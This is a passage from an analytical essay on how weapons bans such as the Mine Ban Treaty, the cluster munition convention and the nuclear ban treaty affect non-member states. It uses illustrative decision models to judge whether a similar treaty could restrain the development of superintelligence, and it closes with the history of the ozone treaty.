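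Obama's 2014 decision also restricted a weapon the military valued. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, still called mines "a valuable tool", as Just Security, a site on national security law, reported at the time. They accepted the policy because it protected existing capabilities while they worked on a substitute. Obama had also exempted Korea, where American planners most expected to need mines. The Stimson Center points out that the mines in the Korean demilitarized zone belong to South Korean forces, so they did not prevent the United States from joining the treaty. Even so, the exemption shows that under a sympathetic president, the United States followed the norm only where mines mattered least.

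Trump cancelled the policy in January 2020. The White House said the policy could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage" in a conflict. Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, called the decision reckless, and he restored the Korea-only rule in 2022.

In November 2024, the Biden administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, said Russia was now leading its attacks with infantry on foot instead of armoured vehicles, so the Ukrainians needed something to slow them down, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024). A second announcement followed in December. The administration described the supply as a "limited exception" to its ban on transfers, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

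This was a hard test of rhetorical entrapment, because Biden had condemned mines in public and in written policy, and the Landmine Monitor's supporters and many allies would remind him of it. He still approved the transfer. His officials felt the need to defend it and to promise that the mines would soon become inert, so the norm still affected the terms of the transfer, but not the decision to make it. The deliveries also ended the long period without an acknowledged transfer between states, which had been one of the treaty's clearest achievements.

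A year later, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced in the US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025) that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy. Hegseth's memo, dated 2 December 2025, ordered a new policy within 90 days and set interim rules until then:

- There are no geographic limits on where American forces may use mines.
- Senior regional commanders can approve their use in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, and only have to notify the secretary afterwards.
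- The services may destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work.
- Every mine must be able to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it.

The last rule, against mines that stay live for decades, is the most durable concession the United States has made, though the treaty also bans mines that expire. No president since the 1990s has tried to bring the long-lived mines back, and even Hegseth, who praised mines as a "force multiplier", kept the restriction. Campaigners did a good deal to discredit those mines. But the United States has also joined a separate agreement that limits them, the amended mines protocol to a convention on conventional weapons, and an army that expects to cross the same ground later has its own reasons to prefer mines that expire.

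In March 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, photographs appeared of what looked like American air-dropped mines near an Iranian village. Several Iranian missile sites lie in the mountains just to the west (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Experts quoted in TRT World's *US land mines seen scattered in Iran pose 'extreme danger' to civilians* (2026) thought this might be the first American use of mines in more than twenty years. The pictures showed anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty allows. They belong to the Gator family, which also includes an anti-personnel type, and crews can load the dispensers with different mixes of the two, according to TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026).

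Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), a letter to Hegseth, asked whether the mines American forces dropped included anti-personnel mines. If they did, the restraint that began in 1991 is over. If American forces deliberately left those mines out, only three months after Hegseth had permitted them, that would be the best evidence in years that the norm still affects American commanders.

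The US Army is investing in faster ways to lay minefields. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes May 2026 tests in which a driverless version of the Volcano laid two minefields without human help. The Volcano is a truck-mounted dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. The tests suggest that the Army no longer considers mines obsolete. They do not show that it plans to return to the antipersonnel mines that the treaty bans, because the Volcano can be loaded with anti-vehicle mines alone.

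### Finland, Poland and the Baltic states

Bower's examples of states that had absorbed the norm while outside the treaty were Finland and Poland, which were good examples at the time. Finland stayed out for years because it had planned to use mines as part of the defence of its border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Poland signed in 1997 but took fifteen years to ratify. Both became parties in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines each.

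Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the change in their security since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). The Baltic and Polish defence ministers had said in March 2025 that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern border. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. Poland's deputy defence minister told Reuters in December 2025 that the country would start producing mines again.

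Before it withdrew, Finland gave up a weapon that its army valued, went without it for more than a decade and spent money on replacing it. The treaty had therefore worked by Bower's own test, which is whether a state did something it would not otherwise have chosen. It is harder to argue that Finns or Poles had internalized the norm, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense of no longer arguing about it. In 2025 Finland debated the treaty for a few months, weighed it against the threat and voted to leave by almost nine to one.

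The five governments also showed little embarrassment about leaving the landmine ban. They left openly, gave the required six months' notice and promised to keep obeying the rest of the law of war. They seem to have judged that a country with a neighbour like Russia could own mines and still be respectable, and their NATO allies did little to dispute this.

Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision and warned that weaker commitments would reduce the stigma around mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. Norway had hosted the 1997 conference that adopted the treaty, so leaving would have done more damage to its standing. It also had less use for mines, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long.

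Outside this region the treaty has held up fairly well. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, and MAG counts 162 countries bound by the ban, compared with 166 in Landmine Monitor a year earlier. Ukraine has not left, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict. Its government says it has suspended the treaty instead, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful, and there are signs that its forces have used mines, some dropped from drones.

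For a superintelligence ban, the five withdrawals are more worrying than the American record because these states, unlike the United States, had accepted the mine treaty. Their parliaments had approved it and they had destroyed their stockpiles, yet they left when mines became useful to them again. A government that came to see superintelligence as necessary for its defence would have an even stronger motive to leave a similar treaty, and could do so just as lawfully.

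### Cluster munitions

Armies have been less willing to give up cluster munitions. A single shell or rocket can scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over an area that would otherwise take many ordinary shells to cover, which matters a great deal to an army running short of ammunition.

At first the United States moved toward the ban. American forces used more than ten thousand cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, but after a strike in Yemen in 2009, no American use was confirmed for many years, even during the long air campaign against Islamic State. In 2008, the year of the treaty, the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only types that left at most 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016 and blamed falling orders and the political difficulty of getting sales approved. Some investors had also begun to exclude makers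 of the weapon.

The Pentagon abandoned its deadline on cluster munitions in 2017, a year before it was due to apply, because it had not found enough replacements and was worried about a war with North Korea. From July 2023 to October 2024, the Biden administration announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. Biden called the first a difficult decision and said the Ukrainians were running out of ammunition. Some of the shells came from American stocks in Germany, which is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Germany did not stop the transfers, so in this case the ban did not exert the pressure through allies that it is supposed to.

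Other states outside the treaty have continued to produce or use cluster munitions more openly. In 2024 the Cluster Munition Monitor, which the same network of campaigners publishes, listed seventeen countries that produced the weapon or reserved the right to do so, all of them outside the treaty. Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar and Syria have used cluster munitions in recent years. Iran has repeatedly fired them at Israel with ballistic missiles since 28 February 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026) confirmed three attacks that hit populated areas and killed at least four civilians. None of these five countries had joined the treaty, and nobody has reported any use by a party since its adoption.

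Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. It had never owned such weapons, so the treaty had only ruled out acquiring and using them in future. Its parliament decided in July 2024 that it wanted that option, because Russia was using them in Ukraine and the Lithuanian army might one day have to do the same.

The cluster munition ban therefore had a smaller and shorter effect on states outside it than the mine ban did. The United States used cluster munitions much less, but it never promised to give them all up, and it supplied them to a country at war sixteen months before it supplied mines. The trade in cluster munitions never stopped the way the mine trade did.

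### Nuclear weapons

Of the three bans, the nuclear ban has had the least effect on states outside it. By late 2025 it had 74 parties, and about 25 more states had signed without ratifying. On the day states adopted it in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. In a 2022 joint statement that Williams quotes, Biden and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, repeated their objections, saying the treaty was at odds with existing disarmament agreements and did not reflect the worsening security situation.

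The United States still tried to weaken support for the nuclear ban. In October 2016 American diplomats sent NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against negotiations, arguing that a ban could make it harder for allies to plan for nuclear war or host American weapons. In 2020, shortly before the treaty entered into force, the Trump administration wrote to governments that had ratified it and asked them to withdraw. These efforts are evidence that American officials feared stigma might work on their allies, though supporters sometimes cite them as evidence that it does work. No ally has closed a base or sent weapons home because of the treaty.

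The number of nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, available for use, rose from about 9,440 in 2022 to about 9,610 in 2025. The world total, which includes retired warheads, fell by almost a fifth, from about 14,900 at the start of 2017 to about 12,200 at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But it fell because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. China's total rose from about 270 to at least 600 over the same eight years. Britain, a democracy with an active disarmament movement, raised the ceiling on its stockpile in March 2021, less than two months after the ban took effect. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

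The ban's makers wanted it to affect weapons, but there is little sign that it has even slowed this growth. Williams calls the prospects for disarmament in the near term "grim", and thinks that a strategy aimed at democracies is "tone-deaf" when authoritarian states are cooperating more closely. Supporters of the treaty, such as the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, dispute that it targets democracies. Williams still credits the treaty with bringing new momentum to nuclear diplomacy, and warns American officials that ignoring it could damage their relations with allies.

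Even the debate has turned against the nuclear ban in some states outside it. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's parties, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third, in March 2025. The first review conference was due to be held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The parties can set priorities and plan help for victims of nuclear tests, but their decisions do not bind the nuclear-armed states. Which outside states sent observers would matter more for judging how the ban affects them.

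A clear majority of Americans supported the nuclear ban treaty when they saw no arguments against it, but critical arguments reduced that support. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), by Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, reports these results from a survey experiment on a national sample of American adults. The researchers showed randomly chosen respondents the kind of arguments officials make against the treaty, then compared their answers with those of respondents who had not seen them.

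Because participants were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the arguments caused the drop. It is weaker evidence of how the arguments would work in politics, where people hear both sides for years and most never think about the treaty. A similar experiment in Japan by the same researchers found that about three quarters of the public wanted their country to join the treaty. Successive Japanese governments have still refused, because they rely on American nuclear protection.

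People who support a ban in the abstract may still accept the weapon in a crisis. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans in 2015 to imagine a war with Iran in which the alternative to a nuclear strike was a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% said they would approve of a strike even if it killed two million Iranian civilians. Polls in which most people oppose building superintelligence deserve the same caution, because they measure what people think before an American president tells them that China is about to build it first.

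### Other explanations for the pattern

The bans seem to affect outsiders less as a weapon's value rises, but with only three treaties, many other differences could produce the same ranking. The most valuable weapon also has the newest ban. The mine treaty has been in force since 1999, the cluster munition treaty since 2010 and the nuclear treaty only since 2021. France and Britain joined the first two and opposed the third. Even if stigma works, the nuclear ban could have had too little time and too few important members to create it. But mine use had already fallen a long way by the time the mine ban was five years old, and there has been no similar change with the nuclear ban at the same age.

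The most serious rival explanation for the mine ban's success is probably that mines had become less useful. In the 1990s the large Western armies expected to fight abroad, on the move, against weaker enemies. They had little need to hold a long border against massed infantry, which is what mines are good for.

Events since 2022 offer a rough test of whether stigma was the main cause of restraint on mines. The treaty, the weapon and most of the governments stayed the same, while the war in Ukraine made mines look useful again. If stigma had been the main cause, restraint should have survived the change, but around Russia's borders it mostly did not. But the great majority of the treaty's members do not face a threat like Russia, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do if they did.

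The effect of alternatives is harder to separate from that of stigma, because stigma can help create alternatives. When the Pentagon decided in 2008 to phase out its less reliable cluster munitions, the Army paid for a new rocket warhead that covers a wide area with tungsten fragments instead of bomblets, so it leaves no unexploded bomblets behind. Without the campaign against cluster munitions, the Army would have had less reason to develop this warhead. So if a state outside a ban gives up a weapon once it has a substitute, campaigners may still deserve part of the credit. They had no comparable success with nuclear weapons, since nobody has found another weapon that deters in the same way.

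The security climate affected all three weapons. Governments negotiated the mine ban in the calmest years since the Second World War, when Russia was weak and the United States had no serious rival. The cluster munition ban came at the end of that period. The nuclear ban came after Russia annexed Crimea, and relations among the great powers have worsened since. The security climate, rather than military value, could explain much of the ranking, although the two are related because weapons become more valuable when governments expect to fight.

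Both explanations make a superintelligence ban in the late 2020s look less likely to work. American and Chinese officials already describe AI as something their countries cannot do without, and the political climate is much closer to that of the nuclear ban than to that of the 1997 landmine ban.

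## Marginal value: does stigma work only on things states can do without?

A weapon can be useful and still have little *marginal value*, which is what a state loses by giving it up while keeping everything else. An army that renounces anti-personnel mines still has anti-vehicle mines, artillery, fences and machine guns, which can serve most of the same purposes. But a country that renounces nuclear weapons has nothing left that deters a nuclear-armed enemy in quite the same way, unless an ally protects it.

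Sceptics argue that bans hold only for weapons of low marginal value, and that stigma is credited with decisions that required governments to sacrifice almost nothing. If they are right, the landmine ban is poor evidence that a superintelligence ban would work, unless the United States and China could do without superintelligence as easily as Britain could do without mines.

### How useful were the banned weapons?

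The fullest evidence on mines comes from *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that covers 26 conflicts since 1940. Its main author, Patrick Blagden, was a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance. He found no case in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. At best they had "a marginal tactical value", and only under demanding conditions. A border minefield does little unless soldiers watch it constantly and can fire on anyone trying to cross. Infantry had sometimes advanced straight through minefields and accepted the casualties. The army that laid the mines also lost some of its own soldiers to them and could not move as freely.

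Fifty-five serving and retired officers from nineteen countries endorsed these conclusions from the ICRC's study *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?* In 2004 ten officers from eight countries, including the United States, reaffirmed them in a follow-up study.

These endorsements are weaker evidence than they look, because the Red Cross had already called for a ban in 1994 and officers who disagreed had no reason to sign. Few weapons decide a war alone, so a weapon could fail Blagden's test and still save many of its users' lives. Russia's defensive minefields in 2023 were probably more useful than most of the minefields he studied.

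In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, an American law professor and army reserve officer, examines a much longer record, from the medieval ban on the crossbow to nuclear weapons. He identifies six traits that affect whether states accept limits on a weapon. He thinks the most important may be effectiveness, meaning that the weapon can reach enemies other weapons can't, or helps decide the war. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons can reach soldiers inside bunkers, and despite the suffering they cause, states have agreed only to restrict their use near civilians. States have been least willing to accept limits on nuclear weapons, and Watts expects the same of any new weapon that could win a war. He also finds that powerful states have often tried to ban weapons that threatened their position, such as submarines, and have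 nearly always failed.

Enthusiasts say superintelligence would be both extremely effective and extremely disruptive. But Watts also counts mines as effective and widely deployed, and thinks patient campaigning made states willing to regulate them anyway, so he does not limit stigma to useless weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), he applied the same traits to weapons that choose their own targets. He concluded that states were unlikely to agree on a specific ban soon, especially because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. The same uncertainty could make governments reluctant to give up superintelligence before they know how useful it would be.

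Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to stability. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, yet nuclear-armed states have kept theirs, while most states have given up chemical weapons. They think governments could agree to ban particular military uses of AI, but that a pledge of "no AI" would be like one of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century.

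All these authors judge military value largely with hindsight. This makes the sceptics' claim hard to test, because a weapon that states have renounced will tend to look like one they did not need.

### Who decides what is useful?

Constructivists, political scientists who study how shared ideas shape what governments want, reply that a weapon's usefulness is partly a matter of opinion. Officers judge usefulness by their training and their idea of what a modern army does, and a norm can change both.

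The history of the mine debate gives them some support. In January 1994 the Red Cross brought together military experts from several countries, who unanimously said they knew of no viable alternative to mines. Yet Blagden could find no systematic study by a military organisation of whether anti-personnel mines worked as well as armies assumed. Two years later, his own group of officers called their value "questionable". The campaign had led people to ask for evidence about a weapon that had not changed. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different members and the second spoke only for themselves.

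Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the magazine Asterisk. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Most of the others weighed the costs and benefits and decided against acquiring them. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more than export controls, sanctions and alliances. But West Germany and Japan, two of the countries that worried Kennedy's advisers, also had American protection, which lowered the marginal value of a bomb of their own.

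Chemical weapons are a better test, because analysts disagree about how useful they are. Watts thinks they never offered enough advantage to count as effective. They did not win the First World War for either side, the gas could blow back on the army that released it, and prepared troops could protect themselves. Scharre and Lamberth point out that gas at least forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. They argue that far more states would use it if military value were all that counted.

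Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Nazi Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas during the Second World War, but Scharre and Lamberth note that it never used gas against powers that could respond in kind. Bashar al-Assad used it in Syria against people who couldn't retaliate. They conclude that in the heat of war, armies hold back because they fear reprisals, not because other countries disapprove.

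Some of the rules are nevertheless hard to explain by military advantage alone, without a norm. Armies may kill enemy soldiers with artillery but may not use tear gas as a weapon against them, though police may use it on rioters. Police also fire expanding bullets, which many armies have renounced since 1899. Scharre and Lamberth think the modern bans on chemical weapons owe something to ancient prohibitions on poison.

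The constructivists therefore seem partly right. A norm helped keep armies from using a weapon of moderate value, but the norm had a very long time to develop, and armies had other ways to fight and feared retaliation. A superintelligence ban signed by states without frontier AI could not create that fear, because its members would have nothing comparable to retaliate with.

### When would an outsider stop?

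A simple decision rule brings these considerations together. A state outside a ban stops the banned activity when

**S + T + R > V**

- *S* is the standing it loses by carrying on.
- *T* is the cost in trade and law, such as embargoes, lawsuits and lost partners.
- *R* is its own expected loss from the activity, including accidents and retaliation.
- *V* is the expected benefit, compared with giving up the activity and keeping everything else.

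The numbers in this table are invented to show how the rule works, and the units are arbitrary.

| Activity | V | S | T | R | S + T + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines, for an army that fights abroad | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Stops |
| Mines, for an army that expects an invasion | 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Continues |
| Nuclear weapons | 100 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 35 | Continues |
| Frontier AI | 100 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 23 | Continues |

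A ban works through *S* and *T*. Without one, the army that fights abroad would keep its mines, because their value of 5 exceeds the 2 points of harm they do to its own side. The ban adds 4 points, for a total of 6, so the army gives them up. If mines had already done 6 points of harm to its own side, the army would have given them up without a ban. Stigma can therefore change a decision only when the value of an activity is somewhat greater than its drawbacks without the ban. In this example, the state would give up nuclear weapons only if the loss of standing rose from 10 to more than 75, and frontier AI only if it rose from 3 to more than 80.

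The two rows on mines resemble Finland's change of course. The stigma did not have to weaken, because the threat from Russia raised *V*.

The rule assumes that a government calculates like a single person, which no government does. Leaders who feel a taboo never make this calculation, and if the constructivists are right, a campaign can also reduce *V*. But the rule helps separate two disagreements about AI, one over how much value a developer state would give up and the other over how much danger it would avoid.

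### What AI is worth to the United States and China

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Business investment rose 12.7%, and investment in information-processing equipment rose 37.4%. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes almost all the growth in investment to AI. He also thinks a stock market lifted by the AI boom drove much of the growth in consumer spending. The boom is also drawing construction workers and other resources away from the rest of the economy.

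Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). A report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts AI's share of growth at around a third. Such estimates can mislead because much of the money buys imported chips and computers, and gross domestic product counts only what a country produces itself. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that these imports subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as AI-related investment added.

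Even if AI's direct contribution to growth is small, an American president who stopped frontier AI would still risk a collapse in construction and share prices, and with it serious political damage. But companies are investing for gains they hope to make, and those gains may not arrive. Slok himself has described productivity improvements so far as limited.

China's government has particularly emphasized spreading AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Beijing may therefore value AI very highly without valuing superintelligence as much.

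Both countries' armed forces want AI too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and China's military has planned for "intelligentized" warfare since at least 2019. Scharre and Lamberth expect many of the benefits to come from unglamorous work, such as predicting when vehicles need repair, processing images and speeding up decisions. An army that gave up AI would therefore perform a little worse at almost everything.

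States have rarely accepted binding limits on technologies of this kind. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, compares AI with earlier information technologies such as the internet, radio and automation. Governments have coordinated radio frequencies and agreed on non-binding norms for cyber operations, but no international agreement restricts automation, although armies have used it since the Second World War. She thinks leaders feel little urgency about harms that are hard to see, especially if controls would mean giving up a national advantage.

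### Would superintelligence be worth having?

These figures are for AI in general, most of which a ban on superintelligence would in principle still allow. The marginal value of superintelligence is what it would add for a state that already has very capable AI, so it could be much higher or lower than the figures suggest.

The highest estimates of a superintelligence's value assume that somebody can control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which the leading superpower in an AI race could eventually neutralize its rivals cheaply and quickly, even those with nuclear weapons, and then dominate the world indefinitely. On this view, the advantage would come from the new weapons that such AI could design and the speed at which it could improve itself. Others think the advantage would be smaller. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall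 and colleagues discuss, argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Rivals might also steal the technology before its owner could exploit the lead.

Some supporters of a ban deny that superintelligence is a prize. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no state that understood the danger would want to build it, because nobody knows how to make such a system follow its operators' intentions, and if it escaped control it would kill everyone, including its builders. On this view, leaders who understood this would want a treaty for their own safety and would help enforce it.

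This argument gives a superintelligence ban an advantage that the landmine ban lacked. Mines mostly hurt people other than the officials who decided to use them, so campaigners had to make those officials care. If superintelligence would kill the president's own children, *R* alone exceeds *V*, and the treaty can work without stigma. Its members would do better trying to convince Washington and Beijing of the danger than trying to shame them.

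The same page's example of North Korea helps the argument less than it first appears to. North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because nuclear war would be suicidal, but it built them in defiance of international law. Its government thought it could own something dangerous and keep it under control, and a government might think the same about superintelligence. Watts observes that even the prospect of human annihilation has not persuaded the nuclear powers to accept specific limits in the law of war.

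Whether leaders would stop depends on how likely they think a disaster is. Suppose a superintelligence under control is worth 100 points to the state that builds it, and losing control does 1,000 points of harm. If the chance of losing control is *p*, then the expected benefit *V* is 100 × (1 − *p*) and the expected harm *R* is 1,000 × *p*. Suppose also that a ban imposes 10 points of lost standing and trade.

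Without a ban, a leader with no serious rival would build if *p* were below about 9.1%, and the ban lowers that threshold to about 8.2%. Stigma would therefore change the decision only for leaders whose estimates fell between those two figures. A leader who thought the danger was 1% would build despite the ban, and one who thought it was 50% wouldn't build even without it. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but beliefs about danger will matter much more than stigma as long as losing control is far worse than disgrace.

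The online material concedes that some state might be reckless enough to gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It describes these odds as far too optimistic. But leaders can find experts to support very different estimates. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, so most did not.

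Others accept the danger but think they can manage it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead because a healthy lead would give it time to make the technology safe. In terms of the rule, he expected the lead to reduce *R*. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way, and Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

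Fear of a rival is the biggest problem for the argument, because even a leader who takes the danger seriously might build superintelligence out of that fear. Suppose that China is certain to build it if the United States does not, and that being dominated by the other side counts as a loss of 100 points and winning as a gain of 100. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the gain and loss cancel out on average. An American president thinks the chance that somebody loses control is 20% if China builds alone and 25% if both race.

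Staying out would spare the president only the extra five percentage points of risk, so *R* is 50, not 250. It would also mean an 80% chance of Chinese domination, so *V* is 80. The table compares this president with two leaders who have no rival to worry about.

| What the leader believes | V | R | S + T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 5%, and no rival is close | 95 | 50 | 10 | Builds |
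| The risk is 25%, and no rival is close | 75 | 250 | 10 | Stops |
| The risk is 20% if the rival builds alone, 25% if both race | 80 | 50 | 10 | Builds |

The last two leaders expect the same 25% risk if they build, but one of them builds anyway. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might reason this way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

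Much of the value in this example is *positional*, meaning that it comes from being ahead of a rival and disappears if both hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of cooperation, offers a measure of each side's temptation to cheat in such a situation. Its temptation ratio is what a state gains from being the only one to break an agreement, divided by what it gains from mutual restraint compared with an open race. Cooperation is structurally feasible when the ratio is below 1 and very difficult when it is between about 1 and 5.

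Suppose the prize and penalties are the same as before, and both states put the risk at 5% if one builds alone and 10% if both race. Mutual restraint is worth 0, breaking out alone is worth 45, and each side loses 100 in a race, so the ratio of gain to loss is 0.45. If they put the risks at 1% and 2% instead, breaking out is worth 89 and each side loses 20 in a race, so the ratio rises to about 4.5. Cooperation is therefore harder when both governments believe superintelligence is less dangerous.

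A ban signed by other countries would not remove this fear, because it would give Washington no assurance about Beijing. It might still persuade officials that the risk is higher than they thought, particularly if respected scientists advised the governments that signed. But the developers would discount a message from countries that could not build superintelligence anyway. The American president in the example may also be wrong about China, which Rendall and colleagues suspect is not racing. They warn that talk of a race could make China start one.

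### Can a state keep useful AI and give up superintelligence?

The claim that developer states would lose little from a superintelligence ban depends on drawing a clear line between the AI they could keep and the AI they would have to give up. Some weapons bans have drawn such a line well. The ban on lasers that permanently blind people allows armies to use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban succeeded partly because its narrow scope meant armies lost very little.

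Nuclear controls are a closer parallel to AI, because countries wanted the same technology for electricity. Robichaud explains that inspectors can concentrate on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because nobody can make a bomb without one or the other. But a state can, without breaking the rules, build up a civilian programme until it is almost ready to assemble a weapon. He thinks the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Large clusters of chips are visible, but outsiders would struggle to tell what they were computing. Separating civilian from military projects would not help much either, since a civilian system could also escape control.

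Some AI is fairly easy to separate from superintelligence. A program that predicts how proteins fold or reads medical scans does one job, and using it doesn't bring anyone much closer to a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything. General models are harder to separate, because the abilities that make them valuable are often the ones that could lead to superintelligence. A model that writes software for a bank can also write software for AI research. Rendall and colleagues describe the role of AI coding agents in building new AI as crucial, and think this may be an early stage of AI improving itself.

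Developers could keep their present models and stop training more capable ones, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. They would probably keep much of the economic benefit for some years, since many businesses are still learning to use existing AI. But they would give up every new general model above the draft's limits, including many that would be far from superintelligent.

A looser limit would reduce this loss, but it would leave developers closer to superintelligence if they misjudged how quickly abilities were growing or if a government decided to break out of the ban. The people most worried about superintelligence therefore want a strict limit, which would make states give up more by joining. American and Chinese leaders who doubt the danger would think they were giving up a decade of medicines, software and military advantages, as well as a machine that nobody has built.

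## Substitutes: what the chemical treaties had that AI may lack

How much American and Chinese leaders would lose under a ban depends on what they could use instead of superintelligence. A *substitute* is something that provides the same service at a cost the user can bear. The companies that used ozone-destroying chemicals found substitutes for nearly all of them, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased the chemicals out, is probably the most successful environmental treaty.

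The United States helped lead the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol and ratified it in April 1988, so the protocol is not an example of a treaty without great powers. By that August only the United States, Mexico and several smaller countries had ratified it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Its history still shows what it took for the leading producers to give up a product that worked well.

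### How the ozone treaty came about

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, cleaned electronics and filled insulating foam. They were cheap and non-toxic. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine speeds up the reactions that turn ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

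The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont came to support a ban. The company first argued that the science was too uncertain, but consumers and regulators in the United States turned against CFC sprays anyway. European companies kept selling them, and American producers lost an estimated fifth of the world market. The industry now had too many factories, which kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade.

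DuPont's chemists had identified replacements by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs were on sale, and the company stopped funding the work. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would thin the ozone layer significantly, and that September the company endorsed international limits.

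DuPont also had a commercial motive. It expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few rivals could make them, but nobody would buy them unless governments took CFCs off the market. Customers could afford the increase because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's price.

The treaty that governments adopted in September 1987 required countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels, cut consumption by 20% by mid-1994 and cut it by another 30% by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Poorer countries had more time. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont's management decided to stop making CFCs.

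In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They also set up a fund through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. The poorer countries had pointed out that industrialized countries used more than 80% of the CFCs.

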